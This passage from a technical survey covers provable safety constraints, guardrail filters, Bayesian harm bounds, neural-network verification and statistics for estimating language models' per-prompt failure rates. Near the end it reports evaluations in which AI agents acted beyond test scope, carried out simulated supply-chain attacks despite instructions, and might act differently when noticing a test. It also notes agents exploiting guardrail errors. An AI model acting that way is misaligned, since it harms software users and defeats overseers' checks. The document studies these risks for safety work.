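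*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) keeps the state $s$ out of an unsafe area where $C\cdot s>d$, without needing the equations of motion. It assumes that the system is deterministic and that the developer can observe how it responds to commands. The method marks out a buffer next to the unsafe area and trains the policy so that $C\cdot s$ never increases inside the buffer. The network is constructed to be exactly affine there. If the dynamics are also affine, the rate of change of $C\cdot s$ is an affine function of the state, so its largest value occurs at a corner of the buffer and the developer has to check only the corners.

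Suppose the rates at the four corners are −0.5, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. With affine dynamics, the rate is at most −0.2 everywhere in the buffer. If nonlinear effects can raise the rate by at most 0.1, it is still at most −0.1 and no trajectory can cross the buffer. Bouvier and colleagues estimate the size of these effects numerically, so an estimate that is too low would undermine the guarantee.

Unlike HardNet, POLICEd RL does not guarantee safety for all weights. The construction makes the policy affine in the buffer, but training still has to find an affine policy that pushes the state away from the limit. The command must also directly affect the first derivative of $C\cdot s$, a condition called relative degree 1. A speed command meets this condition for position, but an acceleration command changes position only through speed, so it has relative degree 2. *Learning to Provably Satisfy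 High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the method to higher degrees by using the buffer to slow the system down before it reaches the limit. It demonstrates this on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

A third approach begins with a formula for a safe command and trains a network to imitate it. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, write the constraints as $A_i+B_i\cdot k<0$ and choose the command $k$ that minimises

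$$J(k)=-\sum_i\frac{\|B_i\|^2+\|k\|^2}{2(A_i+B_i\cdot k)}.$$

This function grows without limit as $k$ approaches the boundary of the safe region, so its minimum lies strictly inside the region. For a single command with the constraint $k<c$, the solution is $k=c-\sqrt{c^2+1}$, which gives −1 for $c=0$ and about −0.24 for $c=2$. The command also varies smoothly with the coefficients, whereas HardNet's correction has a kink where a constraint starts to bind.

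The imitating network takes the coefficients $A_i$ and $B_i$ as its input rather than the state, so one trained network can work for any system with the same numbers of commands and constraints. But Mestres and colleagues point out that the network may violate the inequalities because it only approximates the formula. If the constraints are $-0.01<k<0.01$, an error of 0.02 is enough to violate them. They suggest either adding HardNet's layer, which restores the guarantee but may lose the smoothness, or using the network's output as the starting point for an exact optimisation.

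| Method | Safe for any weights? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet | yes | independent constraints, no more rows than outputs |
| CAffNet | yes | a safe output at every input, few enough groups |
| ConstraintNet | yes | the corners of a convex safe region |
| POLICEd RL | no | successful training, deterministic dynamics |
| neural universal formula | no, unless it has a correction layer | a strictly safe command at every state |

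### Rejecting outputs without a formula

Some language model outputs must also follow exact rules. If a customer-service agent may refund at most $100, a short program can block every larger refund. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls such rules symbolic guardrails and contrasts them with neural guardrails, in which another language model judges the agent's actions. It argues that nobody can reason formally about a neural guardrail's behaviour, because it depends on a language model.

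No one has a formula for whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous, so developers rely on a learned estimate of harm and reject outputs that score too high. Suppose that, at one prompt, the model gives an unsafe response with probability $p$. The filter misses a share $m$ of the unsafe responses and wrongly rejects a share $r$ of the safe ones. If the system samples again after each rejection, the failure rate becomes

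$$\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)(1-r)}.$$

With $p=10\%$, $m=1\%$ and $r=5\%$, the rate falls to 0.12%. On a prompt where the filter misses every unsafe response, it rises to 10.5%, because the filter removes only safe responses. A low average miss rate therefore does not protect every input. Returning a fixed refusal after a rejection, instead of sampling again, at least keeps the rate from rising above $p$.

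### A harm bound from plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the probability of harm for each particular situation and proposed action. It considers many theories of how the world works. Each theory has a prior probability, and Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior probability after the data arrive. Suppose three theories remain and they disagree about an action:

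| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.08 | 5% |
| C | 0.02 | 90% |

The average prediction, weighted by the posterior, is 2.3%, which is a severe underestimate if C is true. The paper therefore bases its bounds on the more pessimistic theories that are still plausible.

The first proposition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The bound uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, which here is C. After enough observations, the true theory almost surely has the highest posterior and keeps it. The selected theory's posterior is then no larger than the true theory's, but its product is at least as large, so it must predict at least as much harm as the true theory does. The same argument applies to every input at once. But the proposition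 doesn't give the number of observations needed, and a developer cannot tell from the data whether there are enough.

The second proposition drops the independence assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha=0.05$, this keeps A and B, and the bound is their highest predicted harm, 5%. With $\alpha=0.01$, it also keeps C, and the bound rises to 90%.

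If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds at all times and for all inputs. The inverse of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that this posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. While the posterior stays above that level, the true theory remains on the list, so the highest prediction on the list is at least the true probability of harm.

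This bound holds at each input, but it requires the exact posterior and a set of theories that includes the true one. It also becomes very conservative when there are many theories. With $2^{100}$ equally probable theories and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below about $4\times10^{-32}$, so even extremely improbable theories can rule out an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depends on a hidden list of ten binary digits. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Because there are only 1,024 possible lists, a program can compute the posterior exactly. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, guardrails blocked any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeded a limit.

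When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail from the second proposition blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average over theories. A guardrail with access to the true probabilities also allowed many explosions at a limit of 10% per step, because 25 steps with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of at least one explosion. To keep the total risk below 5% over 25 steps, the limit has to be about 0.2% per step.

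The researchers also measured how often the second bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of $\alpha$, this happened far more often than the theory guaranteed. But for actions with a true probability of 50%, the bound was usually too low. Most of the successes came from less dangerous actions, so the overall success rate hid failures on the more dangerous ones, where the guardrail mattered most.

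### When a network estimates the posterior

No computer can average over all theories of the real world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore proposes training a neural network to approximate the average prediction directly. This makes the calculation feasible, but the average, which was 2.3% in the three-theory example, is not an upper bound on harm.

The network also adds its own errors, which an agent may learn to exploit. The slot-machine paper lists this as an open problem. If the network misses one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that tries 50,000 harmful actions has a 99% chance of getting at least one past the guardrail.

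A developer can allow for errors by lowering the rejection limit, as Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They express the probability of harm in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Suppose the acceptable risk is 1%, which is −4.6 in log-odds, and the network's estimate can be too low by at most 1. The guardrail should then reject anything with an estimate above −5.6, or 0.37%. This requires a bound on the error at every input, whereas their accuracy argument concerns how often large errors occur. With enough computation, it becomes vanishingly rare for the network to be highly confident on a query where the exact posterior is not.

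Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training produces a network whose errors work together to let a harmful plan through. They group possible networks by training loss and prove that, under their assumptions,

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous network})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits the factor by which training can increase that share. If these were $10^{-9}$ and 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small because a harmful plan needs many coordinated underestimates of risk, and because training never rewards a network for the consequences of its predictions.

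The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and the paper leaves adversarial queries out of scope. But a single honest mistake is enough to break a per-input guarantee. If the network estimates only a 0.1% chance that a dangerous response is harmful, the guardrail releases it, even if the network has no tendency to deceive. The theorem's probability also applies across training runs, so it does not limit the failure rate at any one prompt.

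## Proving a property of the trained network

A network without a layer that satisfies the constraint by design may still be safe, depending on its weights. After training the weights no longer change, so the network is an ordinary function, and we can try to prove that this function is safe. The developer chooses a set of inputs $A$ and a property that the output should have at every input in $A$. A program called a verifier then returns one of three answers:

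1. proved, if the property holds at every input in $A$;
2. counterexample, with an input in $A$ where the property fails;
3. undecided, if the verifier ran out of time or its method was too imprecise.

A proof gives a certified bound for $A$, regardless of how well the training went. If the answer is undecided, the property may or may not hold, so an assessor shouldn't count that answer as a pass.

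The property can be a limit on the command for a controller that gives one command per state, or a minimum gap between action scores for a softmax policy. With two actions, a proof that the unsafe action's score is at least 6.9 below the safe one's throughout $A$ guarantees a failure rate of at most about 0.1% at every input in $A$.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method of proof calculates a range for each unit of the network in turn. Take a network with one input and two hidden units,

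$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the output equals $x$ up to 0.5 and then stays at 0.5, so its true range is $[0,0.5]$. Interval arithmetic finds that the first unit lies in $[0,1]$ and the second in $[0,0.5]$. Subtracting the second range from the first gives

$$[0-0.5,\ 1-0]=[-0.5,\,1].$$

This range contains every possible output, so the method never proves anything false. But the range is too wide to prove the true property $y\le0.6$, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units having the same input. An output of 1 would require the first unit to be 1, which happens only at $x=1$, and the second to be 0, which happens only when $x\le0.5$.

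Splitting the inputs at 0.5 makes both units linear on each half. On the left half, the second unit is zero and $y=x$, which is at most 0.5. On the right half, $y=x-(x-0.5)=0.5$, so the property holds on both halves.

The proof on the right half works because we kept each unit as a formula in $x$, which let $x$ cancel. Plain intervals on that half still give an upper limit of 1. On a piece of width $w$ they give $0.5+w$, so proving $y\le0.6$ takes five pieces of width 0.1. A network with ten inputs that needed five pieces along each input would require about ten million boxes.

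### Linear relaxation and branch and bound

Linear relaxation keeps formulas in $x$ even where a unit bends. Suppose a unit's input $z$ can range from $l<0$ to $u>0$. Two straight lines then enclose its output:

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

Replacing each bending unit with one of its bounding lines gives a bound on the output that is linear in $x$, so the bound reaches its maximum over a box at a corner.

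In the example, only the second unit's input changes sign on $[0,1]$, so $y\le x-\alpha(x-0.5)$. The maximum of this bound is 1 when $\alpha=0$, but 0.5 when $\alpha=1$, which proves the property without any split. Good verifiers therefore optimise the slope $\alpha$.

Let $x$ range from −1 to 1, so that the graphs of both units bend within the range. The upper line for the first unit is $(x+1)/2$, and the best slope for the second is $\alpha=0.5$. The resulting bound is 0.75, which is too loose to prove the property. We can split the problem by the sign of the first unit's input. If $x\le0$, both units are zero and $y=0$. If $x\ge0$, the previous calculation gives $y\le0.5$. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

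Branch and bound automates this reasoning. It computes a bound for each case, sets aside the cases where the bound proves the property, and splits the others again. For a ReLU network, enough splits make every case linear, so with unlimited time the method finds either a proof or a counterexample. But a network with 300 units could require up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

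Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in this annual competition combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, optimises the slopes of its linear bounds by gradient ascent.

### Does a provable network exist?

Two networks can compute the same function even though a property is easier to prove for one than for the other. On $[0,1]$, the network $0.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)$ has the same outputs as the earlier example. Its hidden unit lies in $[0,0.5]$, so interval arithmetic gives the exact output range $[0,0.5]$, which immediately proves $y\le0.6$.

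Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that for any continuous function $f$ on a compact set and any $\delta>0$, there is a ReLU network for which interval arithmetic closely bounds the range of $f$ on every box of inputs in the set. If $f$ ranges from $l$ to $u$ on a box, interval arithmetic on the network gives a range inside $[l-\delta,\,u+\delta]$. A box can be a single point, so the theorem includes ordinary universal approximation.

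The proof cuts $f$ into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$ and builds a small network for each one. Each network sums "bumps", functions that equal 1 on one box of a fine grid and fall to 0 just outside it, and clips the sum at 1. Because of the clipping, interval analysis can overestimate a slice by at most its height. At most four slices contribute error.

The network in this proof can be very large. If the grid divides each input into ten cells, each input has 55 possible intervals. Five inputs then give about 500 million boxes, and a slice may need a bump for many of them. Baader and colleagues leave the required network size to future work.

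The theorem has little bearing on a network that is already trained. The weights of the theorem's network come from a construction, and Baader and colleagues state that they provide no training method. Training could produce weights like those in the first example, which are safe but can't be proved safe with intervals. It could also produce an unsafe function, and a network that closely approximates that function, which is what the theorem would then provide, wouldn't help the developer.

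*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) shows that for some simple classification tasks, no ReLU network can be proved correct with interval arithmetic. The paper places points on a line, two units apart, with alternating labels, and asks for a network that gives the right label throughout a region around each point. If the regions extend until they touch, then with as few as three points, even a ReLU network that labels every region correctly cannot be proved to do so with interval arithmetic.

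This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which allows an error of $\delta$. The output has to change sign where two regions touch, so the margin just inside the boundary is smaller than any fixed $\delta$.

Leaving gaps between the regions helps networks with one hidden layer only a little. If each region extends a distance $a\le1$ on either side of its point, no such network is provable by intervals for $\lceil 2/a\rceil+5$ or more points. For $a=0.5$ that is nine points, even though some one-hidden-layer networks classify them correctly. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier result that two hidden layers are enough to approximate functions in a way intervals can prove, and another that converting an arbitrary network into a provable form is NP-hard.

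These limits apply only to intervals. As the small example showed, branch and bound with linear relaxation can prove properties that intervals cannot. Its main limit is computing time.

### Certified and observed robustness

Researchers have compared proven robustness with observed robustness most often for image classifiers. A network is robust at an image if it labels the image correctly however someone changes the pixels within a set limit. At a limit of 8/255, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change by up to 8. The certified share is the proportion of test images at which a verifier proves the network robust. The share that survives an attack is the proportion for which a search finds no change that causes a wrong label, and it can never be lower than the certified share.

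Ladner and colleagues include results for six networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column is the sum of the certified and undecided shares.

| Images and limit | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Certified or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
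| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 32.4% |

If the verifier settled every image that did not time out, the last column is the highest share that could survive the strongest possible attack. The true robust share then lies between the certified share and this figure. At 2/255, that is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide CIFAR-10 network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard one. The certified share depends on the verifier as well as the network, so the wide network may well be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified share.

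At 8/255 the undecided share is only 1.3%, so the proven and observed results nearly match, but the network is less accurate than an ordinary one. In 2019, Baader and colleagues noted that ordinary CIFAR-10 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, while the network with the best certified share at 8/255, 32.0%, had an accuracy of 49.5%. Seven years later, the certified share in the table is only 3.5 percentage points higher. Baader and colleagues also reported experimental robustness above 50%, but for different networks, so comparing it with 32.0% would mix the effect of the verifier with the effect of the training.

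Two small vision transformers in the competition allow a direct comparison between how many images withstand attack and how many can be proved robust. The test used a perturbation limit of 1/255 and attacked each image from 1,000 starting points, running 100 steps of gradient search from each. It excluded images on which the attack succeeded and images that a simple method could easily verify, and kept 200. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of these (61.5%) and left 77 undecided. The gap would be smaller across all test images, because they include the easily verified ones.

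Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one test image, so each new image needs its own run of the verifier. A certified share of 66% is an estimate of how often such a proof would succeed on new images from the same source.

### From one decision to a whole drive

A controller can satisfy a proved property at every input and still crash. Suppose a verifier proves that a network brakes fully whenever an obstacle is within 10 metres. The car in the emergency-braking example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so if it only starts braking at 10 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s.

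One remedy is to analyse the network and the physics together and calculate which states the car can reach. The errors in these calculations build up, and such guarantees typically cover seconds of driving rather than minutes or hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference, obtain guarantees with no time limit in a different way:

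1. Write down a control envelope, which is a rule that states which commands are permitted in each state.
2. Prove, in a logic for systems that combine software and physics, that any controller that obeys the envelope stays safe forever.
3. Convert the envelope into a formula that links each state to its permitted commands.
4. Use a network verifier to prove that the network's command satisfies this formula in every state the proof covers.

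The network then takes only actions that the envelope permits, so the proof for the envelope also applies to the network. The verifier only has to check one decision at a time.

We can build an envelope for the same car, again with distance $D$, speed $v$ and acceleration $u$. Suppose the controller updates its command every $T$ seconds. The envelope permits $u$ if the car will still be able to stop at the next update:

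$$D-vT-\tfrac12uT^2\ \ge\ \frac{(v+uT)^2}{10}.$$

At 20 m/s with $T=0.1$, a car 50 metres away may keep its speed, because 48 metres will remain at the next update and it needs 40 to stop. At 41 metres it must brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more. If the car can stop in time now and every command satisfies the formula, then by induction it can stop in time at every later update. Unlike the barrier condition for correction layers, this rule allows for a digital controller that acts only at intervals.

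As before, the network has no room for error at exactly the stopping distance unless it clips its command. The developer can instead leave some margin by basing the envelope on slightly weaker braking.

The formula contains squares and products of variables, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which divides such problems into linear ones that existing verifiers can solve. It starts with approximations and uses exact reasoning where a possible counterexample appears. For networks made of linear pieces, the method is complete, so a failed proof comes with a real counterexample.

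They applied the two methods to adaptive cruise control, steering and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In some scenarios, they proved that the aircraft system would stay safe indefinitely. In others the network was unsafe, and the method listed all the regions where the network failed. A developer could use this list to retrain the network or hand control to a backup. Earlier tools could not guarantee safety indefinitely because of approximation errors.

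In the cruise-control model, the car in front drives at constant speed, so the proof does not cover a driver ahead who brakes.

### How far verifiers reach

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table gives its results on six groups of problems.

| Task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
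|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | rules for the advice given | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | safe states lead only to safe states | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| sentence filter | 4,000 | same class for all rephrasings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| photo classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | correct label after pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | correct label after pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
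| traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | correct label after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Other problems involved checking whether outputs rise when inputs rise, whether a predicted power flow respects the grid's limits, and whether a controller keeps a small drone stable.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network, though some of these properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers were about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and linear bounds fit these products less tightly than they fit a ReLU. Even these transformers were simplified, with two or three layers, three attention heads and an easier form of normalisation, and their accuracy was about 60%.

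For low-dimensional controllers, a verifier can cover every state in which the system operates. This gives the strongest kind of per-input claim, because $A$ is then the entire operating range. The safety certificates in the table have two to six state variables. The verifier checked them over the whole bounded state space, and half of them failed.

A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. Most verifiers calculate with rounded numbers, and some contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers used an AI coding tool to write it in two months.

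Rounding can make two verifiers disagree without either losing points. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 properties as proved and 16 as violated, while two other tools found 17 violations. At least one property that α,β-CROWN reported as proved was therefore reported as violated by another tool. The rules accept a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 0.0001, which probably explains the conflict. A developer who needs a reliable proof should leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

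A false proof is hardest to detect when nobody knows a counterexample. Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer properties, but the test could hardly have exposed a false claim because its designers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

#### Language models

Researchers have applied verification to text in the sentence filter, whose two networks recognise questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers generated rephrasings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around all the resulting points, and checked whether the filter gives every point in the box the same class. It did not do so for 61% of the boxes.

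Neither answer applies directly to sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers the rephrasings that the designers generated, but a new rephrasing could fall outside the box. The verifier also checks only the small filter, not the conversion of sentences into numbers.

The closest result for a complete language model is in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which examines GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the most probable next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. It certified this for 40% of 50 samples, with changes of up to 0.002.

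Unlike the proofs above, this certificate depends on a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of samples, but some of those certificates proved wrong in testing. With a factor of 2, no such errors appeared in the 450 cases tested, which is good evidence but does not rule out errors elsewhere. Changes of this size are also probably too small to turn one prompt into another, since tokens are discrete. The certificate also covers only a single next token, while the safety of a response depends on hundreds of tokens sampled in sequence.

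## Estimating each input's failure rate by sampling

No verifier can yet prove a limit on the failure rate of a full language model, so an evaluator has to generate responses and count the unsafe ones. For a controller, the equivalent is to simulate many drives from each starting state. The procedure is:

1. Fix the set of inputs before seeing how the policy behaves on them.
2. Fix the sampling settings, such as the decoding rule and the system prompt, to match deployment.
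3. Fix the judge and the score above which an output counts as unsafe.
4. Draw several outputs for each input and score them.
5. Report how the failure rates vary across inputs, as well as their mean.

Temperature is an important setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token (greedy decoding), and at temperature 1 it samples from its unmodified probabilities. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusals were most consistent at temperature 0. But a test at temperature 0 doesn't measure the failure rate for users who get sampled responses.

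### Two policies with the same mean

Suppose two policies both fail 0.1% of the time. The uniform policy fails at that rate on every prompt, while the concentrated policy always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. If an evaluator draws one response to each of 1,000 random prompts, the number of failures has the same distribution for both policies, so the evaluator can't use it to tell them apart. With 1,000 responses per prompt, $1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%$ of prompts show at least one failure for the uniform policy, compared with 0.1% for the concentrated one.

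In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. They took one greedy response to each request, then 10,000 at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
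| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the change in decoding rule rather than the number of responses. The last column counts a request if even one of its 10,000 responses is harmful, so it doesn't show how often each request fails.

*The Instability of Safety* reports that judging each prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends sampling at least three responses per prompt. Three responses will usually include a failure if the prompt fails half the time, but if it fails 1% of the time, all three will be safe 97% of the time.

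### Limits for one prompt and for many

If a prompt has failure rate $p$, the probability of $k$ safe responses in a row is $(1-p)^k$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

For $k=300$ the limit is 0.99%, and for large $k$ it is close to $3/k$. If $x$ of the responses are unsafe, the limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{x}\binom kj p^j(1-p)^{k-j}=0.05.$$

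One failure in 300 responses, for example, gives a limit of 1.6%.

These limits hold for one prompt at a time. If 1,000 prompts all had failure rates just above 1%, about 50 of them would pass a test with 300 responses each. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of prompts. To claim a rate below 1% on all 1,000 prompts at once, the evaluator needs $k$ safe responses in a row on each prompt, where $0.99^k\le0.00005$. This gives $k=986$, or 986,000 responses in total. The number per prompt grows slowly as prompts are added, reaching 1,673 for a million prompts.

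A policy ten times safer than the claim, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, would usually fail this test, because it would give 986 safe responses in a row on only 37% of prompts. Drawing more responses lets the evaluator tolerate some failures. With 3,000 responses per prompt, the evaluator can accept up to 10 failures and still support the same claim, and the same policy would pass on 99.97% of prompts.

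The claim covers only the tested prompts. If they are a random sample from the deployment distribution and all 1,000 pass, the evaluator can also claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of all prompts have a failure rate above 1%. The evaluator can be at least 90% confident that both claims are true.

The evaluator must also choose the number of responses in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 300 safe responses in a row, even from a policy that fails 2% of the time.

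### Intervals for reported failure rates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reviewed 122 evaluation runs of AI agents in 2026 and found that an agent had acted beyond the scope of the test in 10 of them, a rate of 8.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval, which allows a 2.5% error at each end, runs from 4.0% to 14.6%.

This average combines models with different rates. One of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol contained such actions, a rate of 2.9% with an interval from 0.07% to 15%. The other nine such runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21% with an interval from 10% to 36%. These intervals assume that the runs for each model were independent and had the same chance of failure. If the runs covered different tasks, each figure is an average over tasks rather than the failure rate at one input.

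AISI also tested whether agents would carry out supply-chain attacks, which put malicious code into software that others rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. If each model had 48 runs, the smallest number that fits all three percentages, Astra's interval would be 17% to 44%. The upper limit for GPT-5.5 would be 6%, so the absence of attacks in its runs would not show that it never attacks.

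Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's tests but better on average over ordinary tasks. OpenAI reports that in simulated internal coding tasks, Astra had about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73 in 54,218 tasks, or 0.06% and 0.13%. The two results are compatible because the tests measured different behaviours and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block attacks. The models may also have behaved differently if they noticed the simulation. But someone who saw only the average over coding tasks would have expected Astra to be the safer model in AISI's tests.

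### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

With $n$ prompts and $k$ responses to each, the variance of the estimated mean failure rate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nk}.$$

For a fixed budget $nk$, the second term doesn't change, so sampling one response from each of as many prompts as possible gives the best estimate of the mean. But to learn how failures are distributed across prompts, the evaluator needs several responses per prompt. The table shows four ways to divide 100,000 responses among prompts for the uniform and concentrated policies.

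| Prompts × responses | Standard error of the mean, concentrated policy | Expected prompts with two or more failures: uniform | Expected prompts with two or more failures: concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 × 1 | 0.01 points | 0 | 0 |
| 50,000 × 2 | 0.014 points | 0.05 | 50 |
| 1,000 × 100 | 0.10 points | 4.6 | 1 |
| 100 × 1,000 | 0.32 points | 26 | 0.1 |

Two responses per prompt are enough to separate the policies clearly, but a sample of only 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of the prompts on which the concentrated policy fails. A sensible plan is to draw two responses to each of many prompts, then hundreds more for any prompt that produced a failure. The evaluator should estimate the failure rates of those prompts from the new responses alone, because including the original failures that led to their selection would make the estimates too high.

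*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) presents a method that updates its estimate for each prompt after every response and uses these estimates to pick the next prompt. This takes fewer samples than spreading them evenly across prompts. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool for deciding when to stop repeating evaluation runs.

### Pooling prompts with a beta-binomial model

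A prompt with 100 safe responses has an observed failure rate of zero, but its true rate is probably higher. A beta-binomial model improves the estimate by using the results from other prompts. It assumes that failure rates vary across prompts according to a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, which the evaluator fits to all the counts. The mean rate is $a/(a+b)$, and a smaller $a+b$ means that failures are more concentrated. After $x$ failures in $k$ responses, the estimate for a prompt is

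$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+k}.$$

Suppose the fit gives $a=0.1$ and $b=99.9$, so the mean rate is 0.1%. After 100 safe responses, a prompt's estimated failure rate is 0.05%. After two failures in 100 responses, it is 1.05%, about half the observed rate of 2%.

The model also gives the probability that a prompt's rate exceeds a threshold. A prompt with 100 safe responses has about a 0.6% probability of a true rate above 1%, so an evaluator should expect about six prompts above 1% among 1,000 with this result. The probability is this low mostly because the model pools data across prompts. If the evaluator ignored the other prompts and treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, it would be 36%.

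*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits this kind of model to a few attempts per harmful query, then predicts the share of queries for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds:

$$1-\frac{B(a,b+N)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With the same $a$ and $b$ and 1,000 attempts, the share is about 21%. The prediction depends heavily on the assumed shape. Two responses per prompt determine only the mean and variance of the failure rates, and the beta distribution supplies the rest of the tail by assumption.

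### Reporting the tail

A report can describe the worst prompts with quantiles or with the mean of the worst 5%. For the concentrated policy, the 99th percentile of the failure rates is zero, the mean of the worst 5% is 2%, and the maximum is 100%. The evaluator should report several of these figures because no single one is enough.

Random variation makes the worst prompts look worse than they are. If the uniform policy gives 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the worst 5% of prompts have a mean observed failure rate of about 0.35%, although every prompt has a true rate of 0.1%. The evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the responses to choose the worst prompts and the other half to measure their failure rates. The uniform policy's figure then falls to about 0.1%, while the concentrated policy's stays at 2%.

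### Correcting for the judge's errors

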